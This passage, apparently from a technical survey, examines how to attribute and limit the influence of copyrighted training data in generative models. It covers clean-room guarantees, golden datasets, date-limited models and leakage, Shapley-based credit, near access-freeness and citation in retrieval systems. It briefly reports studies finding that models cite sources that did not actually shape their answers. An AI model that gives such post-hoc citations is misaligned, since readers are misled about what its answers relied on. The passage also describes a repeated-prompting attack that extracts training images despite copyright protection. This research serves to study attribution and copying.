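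Scrubbing deletes B and puts nothing in its place, so it still doesn't reproduce a world in which A never existed. The difference is negligible in the example, where a model trained without either song would use the motif about 1% of the time, compared with 2% if A had never existed. But if B's writer would have had an even chance of using the motif without A, scrubbing would put A's effect at 0.29 when the true figure is 0.17. Scrubbing also deletes whatever B's writer added, such as new lyrics, so A would seem to be responsible for those as well.

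Scrubbing also deletes too little in another respect. Copyright protects expression and not ideas, so a song that only borrows A's style presumably doesn't count as stemming from A and would stay in the training set. These differences matter less for Cohen's purpose than they would for dividing credit, because the clean room only has to guarantee that the model had no access to A's protected expression.

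A user is $\beta$-blameless if, in the clean room for any copyrighted work $c$, including works from which nothing in the dataset stems, the probability of producing something substantially similar to $c$ is at most $\beta$. A training algorithm is $(\kappa,\beta)$-clean if every $\beta$-blameless user, working with the real model, has a probability of at most $\kappa$ of producing something substantially similar to any copyrighted work. The user's whole way of working counts, including repeated prompts and later edits. An earlier standard, near access-freeness, applies to one prompt at a time, and Cohen shows that models can meet it and still allow verbatim copying.

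### Golden datasets and differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one item can affect a trained model, usually by adding random noise during training. A training algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one item and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

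Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give more protection. Several researchers had suggested that differential privacy should also prevent copying, but it protects single items, and a work's expression may appear in many items. If the training set contains both A and B, scrubbing A removes both, and the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{2\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=5$, the factor rises from about 148 to about 22,000.

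Cohen therefore requires the dataset to be "golden", meaning that at most one item in it stems from any one copyrighted work. It could include the cover of the Beatles' album *Abbey Road* or a parody of that cover, but not both. It could include any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright. A song from 1920 is also out of copyright in the United States, so A would have to be more recent for the condition to apply there. The condition is still needed when items are licensed, because a model trained on licensed adaptations could copy an unlicensed original.

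The theorem states that if training is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private and the dataset is golden, then training is $(\kappa,\beta)$-clean whenever

$$\kappa\ge(e^{\varepsilon}N_D+1)\,\beta+N_D\,\delta,$$

where $N_D$ is the number of copyrighted works from which something in the dataset stems. The proof is short. Because the dataset is golden, $D$ and $\mathrm{scrub}(D,c)$ differ by at most one item. A blameless user copies $c$ with probability at most $\beta$ in its clean room, so with the real model the probability is at most $e^{\varepsilon}\beta+\delta$. Adding this up over $N_D$ works gives $N_D(e^{\varepsilon}\beta+\delta)$, and all the copyrighted works that the dataset doesn't draw on add at most another $\beta$.

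Cohen illustrates the theorem with $\varepsilon=5$ and 200,000 copyrighted works. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk of copying, while Stephen King might accept one in a billion. If $\delta$ is negligible, the formula requires $\beta$ to be about $3\times10^{-9}$ for the toast and $3\times10^{-17}$ for King. (Cohen gives $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-15}$, which are too lenient for these inputs.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a $\beta$ between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$. The toast is therefore barely feasible, but King would do better to write without the model, as Cohen suggests.

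The bound is pessimistic because it adds up the risk of copying each work in the dataset, however small. For example, a photorealistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat. Counting only works with similar ideas would reduce $N_D$, probably by a lot, but Cohen leaves this improvement for later.

Cohen describes the result as "of mostly theoretical interest". A golden dataset of tens of thousands of items seems feasible but expensive, and one large enough to train a foundation model from scratch is "hopeless". Building the dataset requires only a way to tell whether two items stem from the same copyrighted work, not the whole dependency graph. An expert could often decide this for a given pair, but 20,000 items make about 200 million pairs, so software would first have to find the pairs likely to share a source. Cohen also suggests commissioning new works whose origins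 are known, or requiring data suppliers to record dependencies and pay for any mistakes. The guarantee still holds for works that follow the rule, even if others break it.

Fine-tuning an existing model needs less data, so Cohen considers it a more promising use. However, the guarantee would then cover only the fine-tuning data. Murata and colleagues' guarantee has the same gap because of SDXL.

The assumption about users is harder to defend. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. People know many copyrighted songs and stories, and the theorem applies only if they avoid reproducing those works when using a model that never had access to them. Cohen strongly believes in being able to do this personally and observes that people avoid copying every day, but admits to having no good argument beyond that.

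A golden dataset tends to stay golden. When a copyright expires, there is one fewer work to consider. New works gain copyright all the time, but nothing already in the dataset can stem from a work created later.

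## What does it add to assume that later works cannot influence earlier ones?

The temporal-order assumption is that everything that influenced a work came before it, so new works can't spoil a golden dataset. Few people would dispute the assumption, and applying it takes no extra work where the dates are reliable. It reduces the number of possible graphs of which works influenced which, because any arrow must point from the earlier work to the later one.

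With three works, each pair could have no arrow or an arrow in either direction, which makes $3^3=27$ graphs. Two of these are loops, in which each work influenced the next and the last influenced the first, so 25 are acyclic. If we know the order of creation, each pair can only have no arrow or an arrow from the earlier work to the later one, which leaves $2^3=8$ graphs, all acyclic.

For $n$ works in a known order, there are $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ possible graphs of which influenced which. *Structure Learning for Directed Trees* (2021) puts the number of acyclic graphs with 40 nodes at over $10^{275}$, and knowing the order reduces this to about $10^{235}$, which is still far too many to search one by one. But any set of arrows from earlier to later works is acyclic, so an analyst can work out the sources of each work separately, without checking whether the combined results contain a cycle.

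If songs A (1920) and B (1960) share a motif, the assumption rules out B as the source of A's motif. It doesn't show whether B's writer took the motif from A, took it from an older folk tune or invented it independently.

### Recovering a graph from repeated histories

Under further conditions, a known order is enough to recover the whole graph from data. Shojaie and Chen (2024), in *Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs From Partial Orderings*, describe the basic method, which predicts each variable from all the earlier ones. If the variables are $X_1,\dots,X_n$ in order, the rule is to draw an arrow from $X_k$ to a later $X_j$ if

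$$X_j \not\perp X_k \mid \{X_i : i<j,\ i\neq k\},$$

which means that $X_k$ still helps to predict $X_j$ when we already know all the other earlier variables. The rule gives the right graph under three conditions, which Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, set out for causal inference in general:

- No hidden common causes: anything that influenced two of the variables is itself one of the variables.
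- The Markov condition: once we know a variable's direct causes, the variables it doesn't affect tell us nothing more about it.
- Faithfulness: variables are independent only where the graph requires it, and not because two effects happen to cancel out.

The proof has two cases. If $X_k$ isn't a direct cause of $X_j$, then all the direct causes of $X_j$ are among the other earlier variables, so $X_k$ adds nothing by the Markov condition. If $X_k$ is a direct cause, it does add something by faithfulness.

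Suppose we could rerun the history of music a thousand times and record whether songs A, B and C, written in that order, contained the motif. C has the motif in 60% of the runs where B has it and 5% of the runs where B lacks it, whether or not A has it. If A also helps to predict B, the graph is A → B → C. If we didn't know the order, the same figures would fit C → B → A equally well, or a graph in which B influenced both A and C.

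But the history of music happened only once, so there is one A, one B and one C. Janzing and Schölkopf identify this as a basic limit of ordinary causal inference, which needs repeated, independent samples from the same joint distribution. Collecting more songs doesn't help, because each new song is a new variable, not another sample of an old one. Retraining a model doesn't help either, because it gives no information about how B's writer responded to A.

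Janzing and Schölkopf propose an alternative for single objects, based on the length of the shortest computer program that produces each one. If $K(x)$ is that length for object $x$, two objects share

$$I(x:y)=K(x)+K(y)-K(x,y)$$

bits of information. Two songs that each take 1,000 bits to describe separately, but only 1,600 together, share 400 bits. The theory has its own version of the Markov condition, in which shared information takes the place of statistical dependence. One difficulty is that no algorithm can compute $K$ in general, so any practical version needs a substitute. Another is that a shared passage is evidence of a causal link only if it isn't too obvious for two people to have thought of separately. Even then, as they say of two similar texts, the later author may have copied the earlier one, or both may have copied a third.

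### What dates leave open

Earlier and later works in a collection can also be similar because of how they were selected, without direct influence or a hidden common source. Suppose an editor compiles an anthology of pairs, each an old song with a newer one that resembles it. The editor chose the pairs for their similarity, so the songs in each will be alike even if none of the later writers had heard the earlier song. *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to tell selection apart from direct influence and hidden common causes. Its theorems assume "no future influencing the past", and they also require a large sample and restrictions on the shape of the causal graph.

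Works from the same period cause a different problem. Suppose B and C both date from 1960, in an unknown order, and an analyst wants to know whether A directly influenced C. If A influenced B and B influenced C, ignoring B makes it look as if A influenced C directly. Controlling for B prevents this error, but if B instead drew on both A and C, controlling for it creates a false link between A and C, because if B has the motif and A doesn't, B is more likely to have got it from C. Shojaie and Chen show that both errors can occur when the order is only partly known. Their algorithm avoids them, but it too needs repeated samples.

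The relevant date may also be hard to establish. Franz Kafka wrote *The Trial* in 1914 and 1915, but it was first published in 1925, so it could hardly have influenced a novelist in 1920 who had no access to the manuscript. Relying on release dates can also rule out real influences, because a song released in 1961 could have influenced one released in 1960 if the writer of the 1960 song had heard a demo. The safest date to use for the earlier work is the date when the later creator first had access to it, but that date is usually the hardest to find out.

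Revised works can seem to violate the assumption. Two novelists who exchange drafts may each influence the other's finished book, so a graph with one node per book would need a loop. Giving each draft its own dated node removes the loop, but a training set usually contains only the finished books.

A later work can't change what an earlier one contained, but it can change how often a model trains on the earlier one. If a cover version becomes a hit, people may upload many more copies of the original recording. The cover then influences the model partly through the original, and without the cover, the model might have learned less from the original.

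### The order of creation and the order of training

The no-anticipation assumption concerns only the order in which works were written, not the order in which a model trains on them. Developers usually shuffle their data, so a model may train on B long before A, even if B's writer took the motif from A. If the model learns the motif from B, A may teach it little more.

The order of creation also doesn't show which works influenced a generated song. The temporal-order assumption eliminates arrows from later works to earlier ones, but everything in the training set is older than the output, so an arrow from any of those works to the output remains possible. A model asked for a song in the style of the 1920s may draw on recordings from the 1920s, imitations from the 1960s and reviews from last year.

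### Influence networks

Researchers have combined dates with resemblance to estimate which works influenced others. *Quantifying Creativity in Art Networks* (Elgammal and Saleh, 2015) connects each painting to later ones and weights each link by visual similarity. It doesn't link paintings from the same year, because its data doesn't show which came first. A painting gets a high creativity score if it differs from earlier paintings and resembles later ones.

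To calculate this, they subtract a threshold from each similarity. If the result is positive, the link continues to point from the earlier painting to the later one. If it is negative, they reverse the link and make its weight positive. The score of painting $i$ is then

$$C_i=\frac{1-\alpha}{N}+\alpha\sum_j \tilde w_{ij}\,\frac{C_j}{N_j},$$

where $N$ is the number of paintings, $\tilde w_{ij}$ is the adjusted weight of the link from $i$ to $j$, and $N_j$ is the total weight of the links into $j$. A painting that closely resembles an earlier one therefore passes part of its score back to it, while a very original painting takes part of the scores of its predecessors.

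The first term allows for resemblance without influence, for example between two painters who followed the same movement. Elgammal and Saleh interpret $1-\alpha$ as the probability of this. They set $\alpha$ to 0.15 in their main analyses, so by their interpretation a resemblance has an 85% chance of not reflecting influence. They chose this value rather than estimating it from the history of art.

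Mistakes in the data showed how strongly the scores depend on dates. One of the highest scores around 1910 went to a Mondrian that actually dates from about 1936. In a larger set of 62,254 paintings, Joe Goode's *Tornado* scored high with a date of 1911, but it was painted in 1991. Elgammal and Saleh tested this dependence by deliberately changing dates. Moving Expressionist paintings back to around 1600 raised their scores by 17% on average, while moving Baroque paintings forward to around 1900 lowered theirs by 10%.

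They take this as evidence that the algorithm works, and it does show that the scores respond to dates as intended. But *Tornado* cannot have influenced anyone before 1991, and the algorithm credited it for resembling paintings made decades earlier. It would give the same credit to a painting that was made in 1911 but had stayed in an attic ever since. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) calls it conceptually wrong that moving a painting back in time makes it more creative. It also notes that the latest works have no successors, so their scores can reflect only novelty.

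Some studies of music use a similar idea. *Novelty and Cultural Evolution in Modern Popular Music* (O'Toole and Horvát, 2022) measures how far a song is from others of the same genre and year, and how far it is from songs released a few years later. It counts a song as showing signs of influence if the later songs are closer to it. However, a song that was simply early in a trend would score as high as one that started it. *Quantifying Novelty and Influence, and the Patterns of Paradigm Shifts* (2019) compares 900 classical piano pieces by their transitions from one group of notes to the next. It finds that the periods named by music historians match the appearance of newly influential composers, which is reassuring but doesn't test any particular claim of influence.

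*Modeling Musical Influence with Topic Models* (Shalit, Weinshall and Chechik, 2013) analysed 24,941 songs from 1922 to 2010 with methods that included Gerrish and Blei's (2010) model of influence between texts. The resulting scores correlated significantly with a measure of influence that people had compiled, and did clearly better than a simpler baseline. This is better evidence than resemblance alone, although the people who compiled the measure may also have relied partly on dates and resemblance.

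### Models that stop at a date

For generative models, the assumption is most useful when developers train only on works made before a certain date. Suppose one trains a music model on everything up to the end of 1919. This excludes song A, and it also excludes everything that stems from A, because all of that must be later than A. Cohen's scrubbing needs a graph of derivations to do this, while a cutoff needs only dates. The remaining works are also the same as they would have been if A had never existed, since A couldn't have affected them. (The surviving copies may not be, because later tastes affect which old works people preserve and scan.)

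If the 1919 model produces the motif, then no work made after 1919 was necessary for a model to produce it. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the cutoff removed a century of other music along with A. A model trained only on old works may also be worse at writing songs in general.

Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a cutoff date, mostly to study the past or to test forecasts without training the model on what happened next. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChronoGPT, which has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) used only texts from 1800 to 1875, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models of Polish from before 1918. Among the largest such models are TypewriterLM and talkie. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick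 and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens with a cutoff of 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens with a cutoff of 1930.

Levine and colleagues asked whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, after seeing a few examples in the prompt. In one case the prompt included a function that encoded text by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. If the cutoff held, the training data contained no modern code, so the model must have produced this answer from the prompt and what it had learned from old text. All the correct programs were very simple, so the experiment provides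 little evidence about whether more complicated programs depend on modern code.

If a model trained only on historical text can't generate something, that is weak evidence that a later work was necessary for it, because the model may just perform poorly. Levine and colleagues also trained a modern counterpart to talkie, with the same design and amount of computation but using web text. The counterpart did better on standard tests, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. They suspect that poor scans of old texts and a different mix of subjects explain some of the rest. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Chronologic* that models trained only on historical text were the best at assigning high probability to historically accurate answers, but could not compete with commercial models at writing answers.

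### When dates leak

The guarantee also depends on keeping later text out of the training data, which has proved difficult. Levine and colleagues mention modern documents with wrong dates and old books with later introductions or footnotes. Modern software for transcribing scans can also insert modern facts. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training data for anachronisms, but its answers still include information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Yet according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it also gives answers that describe a second world war as unlikely. A leak may therefore show up in some answers but not others.

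Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to their sources. The model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 from journals or other series. The library catalogue had dated these by the year the series began, so the filter did not remove later volumes.

Later influences can also enter when developers train the model to answer questions. Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude, to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie started answering in lists. Luo and colleagues restricted TypewriterLM's example answers to words from a historical passage, plus common function words such as "the", but they still used Claude to write the initial questions.

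They tested for leaks in two ways. The first was to measure how improbable descriptions of events from different years were under each model. This improbability began to rise around the cutoff for date-limited models but stayed flat for a modern Llama model. Since this test can't rule out small leaks, they also asked each model to explain 1,744 events that a modern model could describe. In the table, the first figure in each pair counts only answers with the correct year, and the second also counts answers that were informative but lacked the correct year.

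| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff recalled | Events after the cutoff recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, trained on self-generated questions | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

The low figures in the last column are only partly reassuring. TimeCapsule recalled almost nothing from before its cutoff either, so its clean result is very little evidence against leakage. Even talkie missed about half of the earlier events, though its training data probably described many of them, and it would presumably miss leaked events at least as often.

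In November 2026, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar showed in *Reading or Remembering?* that a model can correctly answer questions about events after its training cutoff without leakage. They gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. A ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff reached an AUC of 0.60 for quarters from 2012 to 2024, against 0.5 for guessing. They attribute scores like this to general associations with dates and eras. Tests for leakage should therefore compare a model with one that cannot have trained on the answers, and six of seven modern models scored higher than such a baseline.

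Arunkumar and colleagues also checked membership tests on statements and minutes from the US central bank. The tests sorted documents by period and type, not by whether the model had trained on them. An exact search of OLMo 2's training data found that its central-bank text ended in November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff, so a single cutoff date for a whole training set can be wrong for a particular kind of text.

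### Giving the earlier work credit first

Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, use order to divide credit. Where the ordinary Shapley value averages over every order of arrival, the asymmetric version sorts works into groups, such as years, and considers only the orders in which earlier groups arrive first. For work $i$ in group $G$, with $E$ containing everything from earlier groups, the value is

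$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{S\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\binom{|G|-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(E\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(E\cup S)\big].$$

In the example of the two scans of a poster, suppose that A is older. If either scan is enough for the model to reproduce the poster, A takes the value from 0 to 1, and B then adds nothing. But if the model needs both scans, A adds nothing by itself and B gets all the credit:

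| Rule | Credit to A and B if either suffices | Credit to A and B if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Earlier scan first | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Later scan first | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

The rule therefore favours earlier works when they can substitute for later ones, but later works when they complete something the earlier ones began.

The two songs show how this differs from measuring the effect of a work's existence. Suppose the model's probability of using the motif is 0.01 with neither song, 0.20 with A alone, 0.25 with B alone and 0.30 with both. Counting A first gives 0.19 to A and 0.10 to B, while the ordinary Shapley value gives 0.12 to A and 0.17 to B. Measuring the effect of A's existence would give it 0.28. Both rules give A less because they assume B's file could be in the training data without A. They also give the same credit whether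 B's writer adapted A or had never heard of it.

Retraining can measure all four probabilities, and none depends on when anyone wrote the songs. People who agree on all four can still disagree about whether A should come first, so the order is a rule for dividing the credit. Zheng, Chang and colleagues defend it mainly on grounds of fairness. Under the ordinary Shapley value, a company that packages other people's data could claim half the value just by duplicating the dataset, an outcome they call "counterintuitive and unfair".

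Each term in the calculation is nevertheless a causal effect. The 0.19 is the effect of adding A to a training set that doesn't contain B. If the groups are years, the values of all the works from year $t$ add up to

$$v(\text{works up to year } t)-v(\text{works up to year } t-1),$$

which is the difference between two consecutive date-limited models. This is a genuine answer to the question of what that year's works added to everything before them. It isn't an answer to the question of what the finished model would lose without them, since later works may have made them replaceable.

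An order based on training can describe what actually happened. *Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a developer trains a model on one dataset and then on an identical one. The first raises performance by 5 and the second by 1. If the second would also have added 5 by itself, the ordinary Shapley value gives each dataset 3. The asymmetric version gives them 5 and 1, the improvements the developer would have seen during training. Even here, the 5 doesn't mean that the finished model depends more on the first dataset, because each dataset has a leave-one-out effect of only 1. But if a developer shuffles A and B together, there is no stage of training at which the model has learned from all the works up to 1920 and nothing later.

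Zheng, Huang and colleagues prove that, once the groups are fixed, their rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms adapted from the Shapley value. The axioms don't determine the groups. In this scheme, the operator of a data marketplace chooses the groups before seeing the results, using evidence such as timestamps and records of which data were derived from which. The researchers also measure how much the credit changes when the evidence fits more than one order.

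Grouping works by derivation can give different results from grouping them by date. Suppose song C appeared in 2000, and its writer came up with the motif without knowing A or B. If a model can learn the motif from any one of the three songs alone, grouping by date gives all the credit to A. Grouping by derivation puts A and C in the first group, because neither depends on an earlier song in the set, and B in the second. A and C then get half the credit each, and B gets none, although it is forty years older than C.

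## Can a model be required to credit whatever its output depended on?

Most of the methods so far start from an existing model and try to work out what influenced it. A developer could instead build a system that guarantees that no single work has much influence, so that nobody needs credit. Or the system could guarantee that any work with much influence appears in the output's credit set, the list of items that the system names as sources.

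### Limiting the influence of every work

Differential privacy, on which Cohen's clean-room protection relies, gives the first kind of guarantee. Its limit on the effect of any one item also covers whatever people later do with the model, however many prompts they use. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is 0, and a user of a model trained without a certain song has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending up with its chorus. Training on the song would multiply that chance by at most $e^{0.1}$, to about 1.1 in a billion.

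In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) object that this is both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because it limits every kind of influence, while copyright leaves facts, ideas and old works free for anyone to use. If only one article reports a fact, for example, a model with a strong guarantee can't reliably learn that fact. It is too lenient because a song's melody may also appear in covers and adaptations, which is the same problem that led Cohen to require golden datasets.

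Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a condition designed for copyright, called near access-freeness. It compares the model with a "safe" model that had no access to the work in question. A model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt $x$, output $y$ and copyrighted work $c$,

$$p(y\mid x)\le 2^{k}\,\mathrm{safe}_c(y\mid x).$$

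If the safe model is very unlikely to reproduce the work and $k$ is small, $p$ is also very unlikely to reproduce it. The condition concerns only outputs, so a network could store its whole training set and still pass, as long as it never reproduced any of that data.

The safe model could be retrained without the work, or trained only on things made before the work existed. To avoid training a separate safe model for every work, Vyas and colleagues split the data into two halves and train a model on each. If a work is in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for it. They then give every output the lower of the two models' probabilities and rescale the results to add up to 1.

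Suppose the first model reproduces song A half the time, the second reproduces song B half the time, and they otherwise behave identically. The combined model never produces either song, and every other output becomes twice as likely, so $k=1$. But if each half of the training data contains a scan of the same poster, both models can reproduce the poster, and so can the combined one.

The main technical objection is Cohen's proof that such a model can still allow verbatim copying over many prompts. In the proof, the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin toss, while a leaky model answers prompt number $j$ with a toss slightly biased towards the true value of the $j$th bit of the training data. With $k=0.1$, the true value can come up about 53.6% of the time. A user who repeats each prompt a few thousand times and takes the majority answer can therefore recover the data almost perfectly.

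Nobody would build that model on purpose, but Cohen also describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator with this kind of protection. Prompting the generator repeatedly with a training image's caption and keeping the output closest to that image raised the chance of copying it from 0.40% to 13.64%. They tested a modified version of the protection, so the original might do better. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object on legal grounds that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

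*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies near access-freeness to language models. It combines a strong model that may have memorised copyrighted text with a weaker one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, it takes a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. The weights keep the result within a set distance of the weaker model, and any unused allowance carries over to later tokens. The distance is an average log-probability ratio, so the limits for individual tokens add up to a limit for the whole text.

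The method was tested on six pairs of models, using passages from 16 copyrighted novels. It closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the strong model and the safe one, while keeping most of the strong model's fluency and accuracy.

### Requiring credit only for what mattered

Both guarantees are meant to prevent influence. *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (Livni, Moran and colleagues, 2024) allows it if the algorithm gives credit. The paper's principle is that anyone who doesn't acknowledge an earlier work should have been able to produce the same thing without knowing of that work. The formal version is called counterfactual credit attribution.

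Let $M(S)$ be the result of running an algorithm on dataset $S$, consisting of an output and a credit set $R$. The algorithm is an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-counterfactual credit attributor if, for every dataset $S$ and every item $z_i$ in it, either the algorithm always credits $z_i$ or, for every set $E$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(S)\in E\mid z_i\notin R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S\setminus z_i)\in E]+\delta,$$

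and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. The first probability describes what the algorithm does with the item in the dataset when it doesn't credit it. The second describes what it would do if the item were absent. The definition requires these to be close.

An algorithm that credits everything meets the definition automatically, but its credits are useless. One that never credits anything meets it only if it is differentially private. Between these extremes, the guarantee is more useful the fewer items an algorithm credits, especially if each credited item requires buying a licence. Under this definition an item is either credited or not, whereas the Shapley value gives graded shares.

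The definition handles the two scans of a poster better than the but-for test does. Suppose an algorithm produces the poster if it has either scan. With only scan B in the dataset, it must credit B, because it couldn't have produced the poster without B. With both scans, it can't leave the credit set empty, because removing A would then change the result from the poster with no credits to the poster with a credit to B, and the definition counts the credit set as part of the result. The algorithm is allowed to credit A alone, credit B alone, or choose between them by coin toss. At least one scan therefore gets credit, but the definition doesn't require it to be the artist's own scan rather than a pirate's.

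Livni and colleagues give the support vector machine as an example of an algorithm that meets the definition exactly. This classifier separates two groups of points with the boundary that lies as far as possible from both. If one group is at 1, 2 and 3 on a line and the other is at 7, 8 and 9, the boundary is at 5, halfway between 3 and 7. Removing any of the other points doesn't move the boundary, so the algorithm needs to credit only 3 and 7.

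They also prove a much more general result. Take any family of yes-or-no classifiers that is learnable from examples in the standard theoretical sense. Some algorithm can learn it with $\varepsilon=\delta=0$ while crediting only

$$k=O(d\log n)$$

of the $n$ training examples, where $d$ is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For a given family, going from a thousand examples to a million only doubles this limit. The algorithm is based on AdaBoost, a well-known method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one.

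This works because the choice of which examples to credit can depend heavily on the data. Livni and colleagues also studied a stricter definition that requires this choice to be differentially private. They found that under this definition, crediting a few examples adds almost nothing to what differential privacy allows by itself. Both results are about classifiers, and the credit is for the classifier as a whole, not for any particular answer it gives.

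### When credit at each step doesn't add up

Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, apply the definition to language models. They study credit for documents supplied when the model is already in use, such as those in a database it searches, so their results don't directly concern training data. If they applied the definition to training alone, one fixed list of training items would get credit for everything the model ever wrote. Applying it to training and generation together could give each output its own list, but they expect this to be difficult and leave it for future work.

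A language model writes one token at a time, so an obvious approach is to credit documents for each token and then combine the lists. Cohen and Zhang show that this can fail even when the credit for each token is perfect. Their example has one document and two tokens, a and b:

- The first token is a with probability $p$ and b otherwise, whether or not the document is present. The model credits nothing.
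- After a, with the document present, the model writes a and credits the document half the time, and writes b without credit the other half. Without the document, it always writes b.
- After b, the model always writes a. It credits the document whenever it is present.

Each step satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon=\delta=0$. The document has no effect on the first token. After a, the uncredited continuation is always b, exactly as it would be without the document. After b, the model always credits the document, so there is no further condition to meet. But the complete texts look like this when $p=0.01$:

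| Text | Probability with the document | Credit | Probability without the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5% | The document | 0% |
| ab | 0.5% | None | 1% |
| ba | 99% | The document | 99% |

When the document is present but gets no credit, the text is always ab, whereas it would be ab only 1% of the time if the document were absent. By making $p$ small enough, Cohen and Zhang can break the guarantee for any $\varepsilon$ and any $\delta$ below 1.

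The failure is a selection effect. Whether a text goes uncredited depends on what happens at the second token, so looking only at uncredited texts changes the mix of first tokens, even though the document had no influence on the first token. In Anchored Decoding, by contrast, each limit depends only on the text written so far, so the limits add up.

Unnecessary credit causes much of the trouble in this example, since the document makes no difference after b. If the model didn't credit the document there, about 0.5% of the uncredited texts would be ab, instead of 1%. That is within a factor of two, though still not a perfect match. Cohen and Zhang leave open whether some simple extra condition on the individual steps would guarantee proper credit for the whole text.

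### Adding credit to an existing model

Another approach is to leave the model as it is and build a program around it that works out the credits, which Cohen and Zhang call retrofitting. The program can ask the model for a next token or for the probability of a given token, but can't look inside it. They prove that, for some models that write $\ell$ random bits followed by one more, any such program needs at least on the order of

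$$\frac{2^{\ell}}{\ell\log\ell}$$

queries in the worst case. For $\ell=100$, this is roughly $10^{27}$.

In these models, the document matters only if the first $\ell$ bits happen to match a secret string, in which case it makes the last bit more likely to be 1. Otherwise, every bit is a fair coin toss. Suppose $\ell=100$ and the document reduces the chance of a final 0 after the secret string from 50% to 5%. The secret string followed by 0 is then ten times rarer than it would be without the document. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0$, the uncredited texts must have exactly the same proportions as texts written without the document, so every other uncredited text must become ten times rarer as well. The program therefore has to credit the document for 90% of all texts, although the document can affect only one text in about $10^{30}$.

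This also makes the problem hard. Given the beginning of a text, a program that credits no more than necessary will credit the document often if that beginning matches the secret string, and never if it doesn't. Anyone using the program could therefore work out the string bit by bit. But finding the string by querying the original model requires trying an enormous number of possibilities, so the program must make a comparable number of queries.

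The theorem requires that $\delta$ is 0, that adding credit leaves the probability of every text unchanged, and that the program's probability of crediting the document differs from the minimum possible by less than one half. If $\delta$ were $10^{-30}$ instead of 0, the program in this example wouldn't have to credit the document at all. A developer who can inspect the model might also avoid the problem. Cohen and Zhang themselves doubt whether a definition that demands so much credit for so little influence is right. The result rules out perfect credit by this route, but it doesn't show that useful approximate credit is infeasible.

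### Citing retrieved sources

Many systems already cite documents supplied when they are used. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. *Attribution in the Age of AI* (Hardinges and Bejan, 2026) describes two ways to attach citations. Claude divides retrieved documents into numbered chunks and cites the numbers of those that support its claims. The Pleias-RAG models generate the supporting quotations along with the answer, so a quotation may not match its source exactly. Hardinges and Bejan also mention a study in which more than 30% of responses from leading search-enabled models had no citations.

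A citation of this kind shows that a document supports a claim, but not that the document influenced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model can already answer from its training, but it finds a retrieved document containing the same answer and cites it. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the document.

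In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful in this way on questions based on Wikipedia. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers cited no more faithfully than the model they were trained from, and one did slightly worse.

The influence of a passage in the prompt is much easier to test than that of training data, because removing the passage doesn't require retraining. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end by stating what they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer originally but gave it at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as not influential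 if the model gave that answer in at least three of the repeats, or hadn't followed the suggestion originally.

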